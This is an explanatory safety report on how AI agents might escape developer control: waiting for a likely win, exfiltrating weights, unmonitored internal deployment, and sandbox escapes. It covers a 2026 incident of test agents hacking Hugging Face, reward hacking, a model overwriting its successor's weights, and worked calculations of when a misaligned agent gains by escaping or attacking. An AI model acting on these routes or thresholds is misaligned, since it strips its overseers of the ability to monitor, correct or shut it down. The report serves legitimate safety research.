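# How highly capable AI agents might escape human control, and how likely each route is

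## What the failure pathways are and how they differ

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by running code and using tools, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program will read the code, try a change, run the tests, look at the errors and try again, sometimes for days. AI companies use agents to write software, run experiments and probe the security of computer systems, and much of this work happens on the companies' own machines. An agent that acted against its developer's wishes could escape the developer's control by waiting to act until it expects to succeed, copying itself to outside computers, running unmonitored inside the developer's own systems, or repeatedly breaking out of its test environments.

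How much an agent could do with its freedom depends on its abilities, which grew quickly in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a human expert if the agent has a given chance, usually 50%, of completing it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put the best public models at about a human working week, with the figure doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same models did worse on work that calls for judgment and has no checkable answer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

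### The computers involved

An AI agent usually runs across several computers, although people often talk about "the machine the agent is running on". *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, divides the work among three kinds of computer.

The inference server holds the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. It takes in text and produces text, and many agents share it. A second server runs the harness (Redwood Research calls it the "scaffold"), the software that keeps the agent's notes, calls the model repeatedly and carries out its actions. The third computer, the execution server, runs the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment.

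At each step, the harness sends the task description, the standing instructions and the notes so far to the inference server. The model replies with, say, a command to run. The harness runs the command in the sandbox, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. Because the model only produces text and the harness turns that text into action, the harness is the natural place for a safety check. Before running a command, it can use a weaker but more trusted model to check whether the command looks safe. The harness can then run the command, alert a human or discard the command.

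Redwood Research expects even careless developers to end up with something like this layout, because it is the standard way to build such systems. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first put the harness, sandbox and activity log for its hosted agents in one container, according to its *Scaling Managed Agents*. If the container crashed, everything was lost. The agent's code also ran beside the access credentials, so anyone who tricked the model into reading them could have started new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic then separated the parts and moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

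An agent's opportunities depend on which machines it can access. A Claude agent working on someone's laptop runs its commands there, but its weights sit in a datacentre, so it is no better placed to steal them than any outside hacker. An agent that does AI research inside the company may have a sandbox connected to the internet, to internal chat and code repositories, and to the inference server for experiments that need a model. For some research, the sandbox will probably have to hold a copy of the weights. The agent may also write code that staff later install on the harness and inference servers.

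### The four pathways

The pathway with the fewest warning signs is waiting until an escape is likely to succeed. A misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with what its developer or user intended, might work properly as long as it judges that an escape would fail. During that time it crosses no boundaries, and its logs look like those of a trustworthy agent. When it does act, it takes whichever route is open.

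Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control. The weights have to leave the machine that stores them and then the datacentre, and the copy is useless until a person or program runs it on outside hardware. The simplest version needs a sandbox with both a copy of the weights and an internet connection. Otherwise, the agent has to attack the inference server from the sandbox, or write code that, once installed, sends the weights to the harness server, which can send them over the internet. Redwood Research thinks tampering with the company's code or infrastructure is probably the best option for an agent without human helpers, at least in a company where AI already does most of the work.

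Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses "rogue deployment" for any running copy of a model that lacks the developer's safety measures. An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own computers, without human knowledge or permission. The agent bypasses the official harness. If its sandbox has the weights and suitable chips, the agent can write its own harness there, and Redwood Research thinks twenty lines of simple Python might be enough. If the sandbox has no weights, the agent's harness can still send requests to the official inference server, but this is easier to catch because the company can monitor what reaches that server.

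The last pathway is frequent containment failures. Containment is the set of technical limits on what an agent can reach. It fails when an agent gets outside its sandbox and reaches a system or network that its operators meant to keep from it, through an exploit or a mistake in the set-up. A single failure may do no damage, but each one is another chance of harm, so the risk grows as failures accumulate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out through a server that supplied them with software packages and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

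### Why the probabilities need not sum to one

The four pathways describe different aspects of a failure, so they are not rival forecasts. Waiting is about when an agent acts, self-exfiltration and internal rogue deployment are about what it achieves, and frequent containment failures are about how often the limits break.

A single chain of events can therefore involve all of these pathways. An agent might behave well for months, then use a newly discovered flaw to escape its sandbox, start an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's chips, and have that copy look for a way to send the weights out. Redwood Research considers it plausible that a first rogue deployment of this kind would be tiny, perhaps ten chips for one hour, and would still take thousands of unrestricted steps in search of a more lasting foothold.

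These pathways overlap only partly. An agent with permission to use both the weights and the chips can start an internal rogue deployment without escaping a sandbox. Most sandbox escapes need not lead to theft of the weights or a hidden copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the chance of at least one serious containment failure is 30%, of an internal rogue deployment 6%, and of self-exfiltration 2%. The chance that at least one of these happens is then between 30% and 38%, depending on how often one event leads to another. It is 38% only if no two of them ever occur in the same year, and 30% if the two rarer events happen only in years that also have a containment failure.

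The figures for waiting and containment failures do not belong in that sum. For waiting, the useful figure is the probability that an agent holds back, given that it has aims that call for escape. This could be 90% even if hardly any agent has such aims. For containment failures, the useful figure is a rate. If failures occur independently at an average of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is already 95% at three a year. At higher rates this probability barely changes, so we need the number of failures to distinguish a safe year from a terrible one.

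The four pathways do not cover everything that could go wrong. Redwood Research describes disasters in which every safety measure stays in place but fails to catch the problem, for instance because an agent quietly sabotages safety research. People can also steal a model, or run it without permission, even if the model does nothing to bring this about.

### Likelihood, severity and visibility

People discussing this subject also mix up how likely a pathway is, how bad it would be, and how much of it anyone would see beforehand.

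Any of these pathways could lead to a disaster, but none is itself the disaster. Redwood Research splits the danger into two steps. First an agent gets free of the safety measures, then it uses its freedom to do something terrible, such as amassing power or starting a war. An agent not far smarter than people would need many difficult actions to complete the second step, and a working monitor has a chance to catch each one. Getting free may take very few actions, and it is dangerous mainly because it removes the checks on everything the agent does afterward.

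On this view, the more likely failure can be the less severe one. Redwood Research suspects that internal rogue deployments are much harder to prevent than the theft of weights, since a simple cap on outgoing data may be enough to expose the theft. But an internal deployment is easier to end, because the company knows where its datacentre is and can, at great expense, shut it down entirely. Nobody can do that for a copy on unknown machines abroad. Redwood Research still leans towards the internal kind as the bigger problem, at least where agents work with direct access to the weights, but that judgment depends on optimism about the data caps. Someone who trusts the caps less could accept the rest of the analysis and still consider theft the bigger problem.

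The pathways differ in how visible they are. Containment failures leave logs, outages and complaints from other companies. The theft of weights should show up as a large outgoing transfer, but only once the theft is under way. An agent that behaves well while waiting for an opportunity leaves no sign of its intent. If a year of records shows many sandbox escapes and no attempted theft, that is good evidence that sandbox escapes are common, but poor evidence that no agent is waiting, because a trustworthy agent and a waiting one would have produced the same records.

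People may also fail to act on warning signs they can see. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity on June 27, about two weeks before the intrusion, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Breaking rules for a task and seeking independence

One agent may break out of its sandbox to get the answer to its test, while another could use the same exploit to keep operating where nobody can correct it or switch it off. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog essay from July 2026, credits Samuel Hammond with a version of this distinction, between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control.

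Experts disagreed about whether OpenAI's agents were "rogue", as the press called them. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word because the agent had a task and cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts it if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the agent had malicious goals of its own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the "didn't go rogue" framing deeply misleading, but grants that the model did not replace its given objective with a new one. The disagreement is largely verbal, since all three can accept that the goal came from OpenAI and that the means were unacceptable.

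The evidence on the agents' motive is mostly consistent. OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of attempts to solve the test, a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing what was asked. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), outside investigators who spent six days at the company, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds. They also found that where the agents reasoned about doctoring their own records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not a human. The investigation did not cover whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

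The distinction matters because the two motives make different pathways likely. An agent that only wants to pass its test has little reason to wait, since the test will end, and little use afterwards for a copy of itself on outside computers. It would probably cause frequent containment failures that are fairly easy to notice. An agent that wants lasting independence has reason to avoid such failures, because each one puts its operators on guard.

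Task-driven behaviour and the pursuit of independence can overlap. Even a purely task-driven agent may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not then finish its task. Astral Codex Ten argues, more generally, that training on tasks may instil a drive to gain any useful capability, and the means of independence are useful for almost anything. The OpenAI agents also fit the "task-driven" label less well than the company's summary suggests. Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own tests to run experiments that would help the others cheat.

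One way to tell the motives apart is to watch what an agent does when breaking the rules no longer helps with its task. There is a little evidence of this kind from July. An agent that had organised much of the cheating sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, probably because an outside process killed them, so nobody saw what they would have done after succeeding.

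## The argument that a well-calibrated agent would wait until it could succeed

A warning shot is a visible failure that reveals a danger before it causes irreversible harm. If an AI agent tried to seize power and failed, companies and governments would have proof of the danger and time to respond. They might not get this warning from a well-calibrated agent, meaning one whose estimates of its own chances match how often it succeeds. Such an agent succeeds in about 70% of the attempts it rates at 70%. It would know that an early attempt was likely to fail, so it would have little reason to make one.

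### Three skills and the order in which they arrive

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger started a debate about this in 2020 by predicting that advanced AI systems would mostly be alike. Training a system costs far more than running it, so its owner would run many copies, and most other organisations would pay to use those copies instead of training their own. Rivals who did train their own would imitate a method that had already worked. If the original system was misaligned and nobody detected it during training, the rest would be misaligned too. Hubinger expected such systems to coordinate easily and turn on their operators together, at a point when nobody could undo the result.

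Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that this story requires AI systems as a group to jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated betrayal, with nothing visible in between. Shah thought the usual reasons to expect gradual progress in single systems apply just as well to groups.

Another participant answered that no jump is necessary, because three different skills could each improve smoothly: taking over (gaining so much control that people could not take it back), deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work yet. If an agent becomes good at deception and at judging its chances before it can take over, it will know that an attempt would fail and can hide its interest in trying. Its first serious attempt would then come when it will probably succeed.

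Sailors planning a mutiny likewise keep quiet until enough of the crew has joined them, so the captain sees no weak attempts beforehand, even though discontent grew gradually.

The conclusion depends on the order in which the skills arrive, and there is no proof that they will arrive in the dangerous order. If skill at deception lags, developers may notice the agent's aims during training. If self-judgment lags, the agent may try too soon. There is some reason to expect self-judgment to lag. An agent can practise hacking against thousands of test systems, but it cannot practise overpowering a company or a government. It therefore cannot check its estimates of whether it would succeed, and the best models are still weaker at judgments that cannot be checked.

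### What would count as a warning

Shah listed several ways people could still get a warning. An agent might be too incompetent to hide what it is doing, or it might attempt a deceptive plan and get caught. It might expect to be replaced and gamble on a plan it knows is weak. Researchers might convincingly demonstrate that a system is misaligned, or another AI system might expose it. Shah accepted that similarity between systems makes exposure by another AI less likely, but thought it hardly affects the other ways.

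Hubinger disagreed about some of these, arguing that a plan is harder to foil if many similar agents act together, and that an agent about to be replaced has less to lose if its replacement will want much the same things. Hubinger added that an agent that cannot hide its deception should be caught in training, and the developer would then not release it. Shah counts such a discovery as a warning shot, but Hubinger reserves the term for cases where a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm.

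Shah also drew a comparison with people, who often deceive one another for small stakes. Nobody expects a person to wait until they can conquer the world before telling a lie. One reply is that small deceptions get punished. If a company's chief executive finds that an AI has tricked the company out of money, the executive will shut it down, which ends its plans. But an agent with a short-term goal might still attempt a small deception, because it might not care what happens after the money is spent.

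The two sides were closer than they first seemed. Shah granted that the mutiny argument is plausible for takeover attempts, and put the chance of seeing a failed one at only 20%. For lesser warnings, Shah's estimates were much higher:

| Kind of warning | Shah's example | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Slight damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
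| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up a building after hiding its plan from everyone | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to seize control of the world and fails | 20% |

These figures assume that progress is gradual and that the underlying problem is still unsolved when AI systems able to cause each level of damage are doing a significant amount of work.

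The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face belongs in the second row, since a person who broke into a company's systems would be committing a crime. To that extent, Shah was right. But those agents were cheating on a test, so the attack provides little evidence about whether some other agent is waiting until it can succeed.

People still disagree about how the world would respond to lesser warnings. Shah expected them to make institutions much more careful. The defender of the mutiny argument expected only a moderate increase in caution, and thought a large one would require a failed takeover, which may never happen. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, is also pessimistic. It lists warning signs that have already appeared, including Claude models that cheated on coding problems and a version of OpenAI's o1 that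 tried to overwrite its successor's weights. It predicts that future warnings will be unclear too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and finds it quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response.

### The decision rule

A short calculation shows when waiting pays. Let S be the value that the agent places on success, F the value it places on failure, and W the value it places on waiting. If it acts now, it succeeds with probability p, so acting is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. The agent prefers to act when

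pS + (1 − p)F > W.

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(S − F) > W − F. Since the agent prefers success to failure, S − F is positive, and dividing by it gives the threshold:

p > (W − F) / (S − F).

Suppose S = 100 and F = 0, so the threshold is W/100. Suppose also that the agent expects a 90% chance of success if it tries later and a 90% chance of surviving until then with its aims intact, and that being replaced is worth 0 to it, the same as failure. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, so the agent acts now only if its current chance of success is above 81%. An agent with a 60% chance today would therefore wait.

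If the chance of survival is 30% instead and everything else stays the same, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27, and the threshold falls to 0.27. With the same 60% chance of success, the agent now acts at once.

By the same reasoning, if failure and replacement are both worth nothing to the agent, it should keep waiting as long as the percentage increase in its chance of success each month is greater than its monthly risk of being replaced. Suppose its chance is 50% and rises by two percentage points a month, which is a 4% increase. It should wait if its risk of replacement is 3% a month and act if the risk is 10%.

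An agent in this position would not wait until it was certain to succeed. Once its chance of success reaches 95%, waiting can add at most five percentage points, and a 3% monthly risk of being replaced outweighs that gain within two months.

### Why an agent might expect to be replaced

AI developers retire old models and retrain current ones, and either could ruin a misaligned agent's plans. If training replaces one strange goal with another, the developer may see no difference, but for the agent with the original goal, the change is as bad as deletion.

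An agent that understands its training might try to protect its goal by doing whatever earns a high score. Its score would then no longer depend on its goal, so training would put no particular pressure on the goal to change or stay the same. The goal might still drift as a side effect of other changes. An agent could try to prevent this by steering its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking, but that looks very difficult. An agent may well become able to attempt an escape before it can do this reliably, and in that case it is under pressure to act before its goal drifts.

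*Preparing for a warning shot* concludes that if a model expects its values to change before it is capable of takeover, people might see clumsy or partial attempts, such as a model taking over a lab to give itself computing power. The o1 version that tried to overwrite its successor's weights did something of this kind, but we cannot tell from one such episode how often models would do it unprompted.

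The rapid pace of AI progress also gives an agent a reason to act early, because agents improve mainly when developers release new models. A particular set of weights does not become much more capable over time. An agent that waits may benefit if people give it more access, more trust or better tools, but most of the growth in ability will go to its successors, so waiting largely means leaving the escape to another model.

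Whether that is acceptable depends on what the successor wants. Suppose again that the agent has a 30% chance of surviving, but that replacement is worth 60 to it instead of 0, because the next model will pursue roughly similar aims. Waiting is now worth 27 + 0.7 × 60 = 69, and the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.69. The argument therefore depends heavily on Hubinger's claim that AI systems will be alike. Shah questioned this claim, arguing that two misaligned models from the same developer need not be misaligned in the same direction.

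An agent under pressure could also try something short of takeover, such as copying its weights to an outside computer to avoid replacement and waiting there. If the outside copy would have a 90% chance of surviving until the later takeover attempt, a successful escape is worth 81. If the agent expects only a 30% chance of surviving inside the company, waiting there is worth 27, so it should try to escape if its chance of getting out is better than 27/81, or one in three. An agent with a 90% chance of surviving inside the company gains nothing by escaping and risks discovery. The faster developers replace their models, the more reason a misaligned model has to try to escape early, even when defenders have a fair chance of catching it.

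### What happens when the agent misjudges its chances

So far the agent has known its true chance of success. Suppose instead that it overestimates this chance by 0.3. If its threshold is 0.81, it would act when its true chance is only 0.51. If its threshold is 0.27, it would act even with no chance of success, because it would believe its chance was 0.3.

Overconfidence could also affect the value an agent places on waiting. An agent that overrates its later chances as much as its present ones would think that later success was certain. Waiting would seem to be worth 90, so it would act at a believed chance of 0.90 and a true chance of 0.60. Overconfidence therefore hurries an agent less when the agent also overrates its later chances. An agent that overrates its skill at hiding may even wait longer than it should, which gives its developer more time to find it. An underconfident agent also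 waits too long, but succeeds more often when it does act. Researchers can measure how far real agents misjudge themselves.

The true chance of success also determines how many failures people should expect to see. If attempts are independent, each succeeds with probability p, and they continue until one works, the expected number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p. This gives 9 failures when p is 0.1, one when p is 0.5, and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The overconfident agent, which acts when its true chance of success is 0.51, would fail about 0.96 times on average before succeeding, compared with about 0.23 times for a well-calibrated agent that acts at 0.81. A moderate error in self-judgment therefore makes failed attempts about four times as common.

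The average number of failures before the first success can mislead, because the first attempt succeeds with probability p. At p = 0.5, the average is one failure, but half the time there are none.

Real attempts would not be independent, because agents that share weights, tools and targets also share strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that p, the chance of success, is either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, and stays the same for every attempt. The first attempt still has an even chance of success, but the expected number of failures before the first success rises from 1 to about 4.6. This is because the average is 9 failures when p is 0.1 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. A history with no failures would then offer little reassurance, and a long run of failures would suggest that the defences are good.

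A failed attempt may also prevent later ones, because people who notice it can shut the agent down, fix the flaw it used or stop running similar models. Suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of prompting a response that ends the danger for good. If agents act when their true chance of success is 81%, the probability that one of them eventually succeeds is about 90%. If they act at 27%, it is about 43%. Impatient agents are therefore safer for everyone else, provided that people respond to failures. If nobody ever responds, repeated attempts at either level eventually succeed.

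### Would early agents reason this well?

The decision rule describes an agent that compares its options and picks the best one. The earliest agents with any chance of a takeover may not do this reliably. Some might break out too early or wait too long. Such an agent could be far better than any human at finding software flaws but worse than most at predicting how people will react.

One reply is that an agent with even a 5% or so chance of overpowering humanity would have to be good at reasoning in general, so it should also decide well when to act. This seems right about the agent's understanding of the outside world, but less convincing about how it treats its own future. Training rewards agents for finishing tasks, and few tasks require an agent to weigh its present goals against those of a later version of itself, so an agent that is good at finishing tasks may not be good at weighing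 those goals.

*Preparing for a warning shot* adds that current systems are "jagged", meaning extremely competent in some domains and very weak in others. A jagged agent might be good enough at hacking to escape, but overlook some practical constraint and fail visibly.

The number of misaligned agents also matters, because people would see the earliest attempt by any of them, and the agent that moves earliest is likely to be the one that most overrates its chances. For example, suppose 1,000 misaligned agents each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance, and each makes its own estimate of the time required. If the estimates average ten years with a standard deviation of two years, most are not far off. But the lowest estimate will most likely be about 3.8 years, and that agent would attack more than six years too soon. With ten agents, the earliest attack would most likely come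 after about seven years, which is still too soon.

This calculation assumes that the agents make independent mistakes, but in Hubinger's picture they do not. If the agents are near-copies, they will mostly make the same mistakes. If 90% of the variance in their estimates comes from an error they all share, the earliest of the 1,000 attacks typically comes after about eight years instead of four, and the rest follow more closely. If the shared error makes them too cautious, there may be no early attack.

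If there are many different misaligned agents, the most reckless of them should therefore produce warnings, but there may be no warnings if the agents are all copies of one. The AI industry of 2026 has some of both, since several developers train their own models and each model has a very large number of copies. Copies of the same model can still behave differently because people give them different tasks, tools and instructions. Shah similarly expected in 2020 that systems would share their basic methods but differ in the training that fits them for particular jobs.

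### Carlsmith's conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what must be true before an agent would rationally try to take over. He assumes, as the waiting argument does, that the agent is at least decently calibrated. His answer also applies to lesser moves such as self-exfiltration or resisting shutdown.

Some of his conditions concern the agent's abilities. It must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. It must also consider a wide enough range of plans to include takeover.

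Other conditions concern the agent's goals. It has to care about how its actions affect the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to be useful. Taking over the world wouldn't help someone get coffee within five minutes if the takeover took longer than that. The agents in the July attack may have failed this condition too.

Even when these conditions hold, the agent's incentives must still favour takeover. Carlsmith considers how much the agent would gain from success, how bad it would find failure, how it feels about the acts required along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and what it could get by behaving well. Most of these fit into the decision rule. Suppose the agent with a 30% chance of survival and a threshold of 0.27 values a failed takeover at −100, while replacement is still worth 0. A later attempt is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so waiting is worth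 0.3 × 80 = 24. The threshold rises to (24 + 100)/200 = 0.62, so the agent would wait unless its chance of success now were above 62%, even though it expects to be replaced.

Carlsmith mainly criticises older arguments for AI risk, which he thinks rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily and in many different ways. If so, the details of an agent's motives hardly matter. An agent that is almost sure to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure, and one with many routes available can choose a route that breaks none of its rules. The details matter a great deal if its chance of success is well below 100%. And if every available route requires lying to people or hacking datacentres, even a fairly crude aversion to lying and hacking might be enough to stop it.

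This also limits the waiting argument. An agent that would act at 0.81 could not easily take over, so its developer may be able to change its decision by making failure worse, or good behaviour better, for the agent. Carlsmith concedes that far more capable agents may come later, and that his point would help less with them. But he thinks the earlier, weaker agents still matter, because people could use them to improve safety research and security before the stronger ones arrive.

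### Trade, persuasion and openness

An agent too weak to take over has other ways to get what it wants. It could offer people useful work in return for something it values. It could ask for legal rights and then use them. It could also argue for its values in public, and its writings might still persuade people after its developer had deleted it. Humans use these methods far more often than they try to seize power.

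Under the decision rule, a good alternative makes waiting more valuable. If the agent with a threshold of 0.27 could get something worth 50 through an honest bargain, it would not attempt a takeover unless its chance of success were at least 50%. Bargaining also requires the agent to admit that its values differ from other people's, so its developer would learn about those values.

A related view is that agents with unusual values would mostly show them openly. An agent that talks to millions of people could spread its tastes by mentioning them or treating them as normal. This would probably gain it a little influence, whereas a takeover attempt would have a slim chance of gaining it complete control. Influence over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% as much as control of the whole, and most agents would find it much easier to get. If this is right, people should see plenty of odd but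 harmless advocacy from misaligned agents long before a takeover attempt, and not seeing it would be mildly reassuring.

This may be wrong for several reasons. An agent can build an audience now and use it to prepare for a takeover later. It may also have goals that partial success does not satisfy. And peaceful trade is more profitable than force partly because war destroys factories and kills the people who know how to run them. An agent that could copy its best workers and rebuild quickly would lose less by fighting. Defenders of the peaceful view answer that such an agent would have to overcome other capable AI systems as well as humans, which would increase its losses again. On this view, even a very powerful agent might prefer to become rich by lawful means, because it would lose more than it gained by seizing the last small share of the world's wealth.

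The more immediate difficulty is that a company will retrain or replace a model it notices promoting strange values. An agent that foresees this has less to gain from being open about its values, and training that penalises visible oddities may leave mainly agents that hide them. Some might use manipulation too subtle for the training to catch, and others might stay silent and wait. An honest bargain is worth 50 to an agent only if it believes its developer would keep the bargain after learning what the agent wants.

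## How well AI agents predict their own success

Overconfidence is the success rate an agent predicts for itself minus the rate it achieves. Discriminatory power is the agent's ability to distinguish tasks it can do from tasks it can't. Researchers measure this ability with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). They pair each task the agent solved with each task it failed, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the agent gave the solved task a higher chance of success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

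Suppose an agent estimates its chances of solving four tasks at 90%, 85%, 80% and 65%. It then solves the tasks it rated at 90% and 80% and fails the other two. It predicted 80% on average and achieved 50%, so it was overconfident by 30 points. Pairing each success with each failure gives four pairs. The agent rated the success higher in every pair except the 80% success and the 85% failure, so its AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

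Subtracting 30 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence but leave the AUROC at 0.75. An agent that gave every task a 50% chance of success would not be overconfident either, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its estimates would be useless for choosing between tasks.

An agent waiting for a chance to escape has to do well on both measures. If it is overconfident, it will act when its real chance of success is below its threshold. If it is poor at telling good opportunities from bad ones, the one it chooses will be little better than a random one, however long it waits.

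### Short tasks and paid contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. Before each attempt, they asked the model for the probability that it would succeed, and warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. They switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task there before giving a probability.

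Every model overestimated its chances of success, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at telling this than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were better at it and less overconfident, but most Claude models still distinguished the tasks less well, as measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models.

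The researchers then told each model that it was a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in a row. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it was shown the result before the next offer. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts. Across these sequences, the model could solve half of the contracts. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

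GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its profits rose because it took fewer risks. Its AUROC did not rise, so it was no better than before at telling which contracts it could complete. None of the models fully corrected its overconfidence, and after failing half the time, they all still predicted that they would succeed more than half the time.

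Given these inflated estimates, the models' decisions were roughly rational. Each model had a cut-off and fairly consistently accepted contracts when it rated its chance of success above that level and declined them when it rated its chance below. The cut-off also shows how a model weighs gains against losses. A model that risks a dollar to win a dollar only when it sees at least a 70% chance of success weighs the loss about 2.3 times as heavily as the gain (0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3). All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

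This is some evidence that a decision rule describes fairly well how models choose, at least for small bets when the prompt tells them to maximise profit. The models' stated estimates also predicted what they did, which suggests that the models act on them.

### Longer tasks

An escape would take many steps, and an agent might learn more about its chances along the way. Barkan and colleagues tested this on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 70 tool calls per task and, after each call, had the model estimate its chance of eventually fixing the bug.

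Most of the models did not get better at estimating their chances of success as they worked, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and by the later steps their AUROC was lower than at the start. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

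*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 harder tasks. One agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during or after the attempt.

| Model | Tasks solved | Success predicted after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
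| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The agents seem to have judged success slightly better before seeing a solution than after. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassures the agent reviewing it. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, but seeing the finished work did not appear to help.

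The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark, well below its actual success rate of 27%. The opposite happened with the Claude Sonnet models, perhaps because a separate agent made these estimates or because these tasks were harder. Confidence fell about as much on tasks the agents solved as on tasks they failed, so the drop was of little use in predicting the outcome. An agent that lost confidence like this halfway through an escape might abandon a plan that would have worked and leave traces of it behind.

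Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell almost equally for good and bad patches, so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked as well. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad patches, which suggests the prompt helped them tell good patches from bad, but the sample is too small to be sure. The technique requires only a change of prompt, and an agent could use it on its own plans.

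### Training agents to foresee failure

Developers can also train for better predictions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries each task several times and the developer records which attempts succeed, so the data are already there. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, with 7 billion parameters, state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to

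1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. Under this rule an honest estimate pays best. An agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, and only 0.43 by stating 90%.

After the model trained on recorded attempts at text games and simulated shopping, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But in two of the three settings, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did at least as well.

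Hathidara also trained the agent while it played one of the games. The average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. But its AUROC over the first three steps also rose, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent solved as many tasks as before.

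The agent became better at recognising, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not become detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although it improved somewhat early on in another game. For an agent considering an escape, knowing which tasks are beyond it is the more useful skill, because it helps the agent decide whether to start. However, this agent made 2,880 attempts in the first game during training, each with a known outcome, and an agent attempting a takeover would have no such practice.

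### Guessing at facts

The models in the coding studies date from 2025 or earlier. Models released in the autumn of 2026 have been tested on a related skill, admitting ignorance. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) tests factual knowledge, awarding a point for a right answer, deducting one for a wrong answer and giving zero for declining to answer. As with the coding contracts, answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The firm's "hallucination rate" shows how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals.

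Some of the best models still guess more often than they decline when they lack the answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol guessed in 55% of such cases and GPT-6.2 Astra in 59%. Even so, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than Astra.

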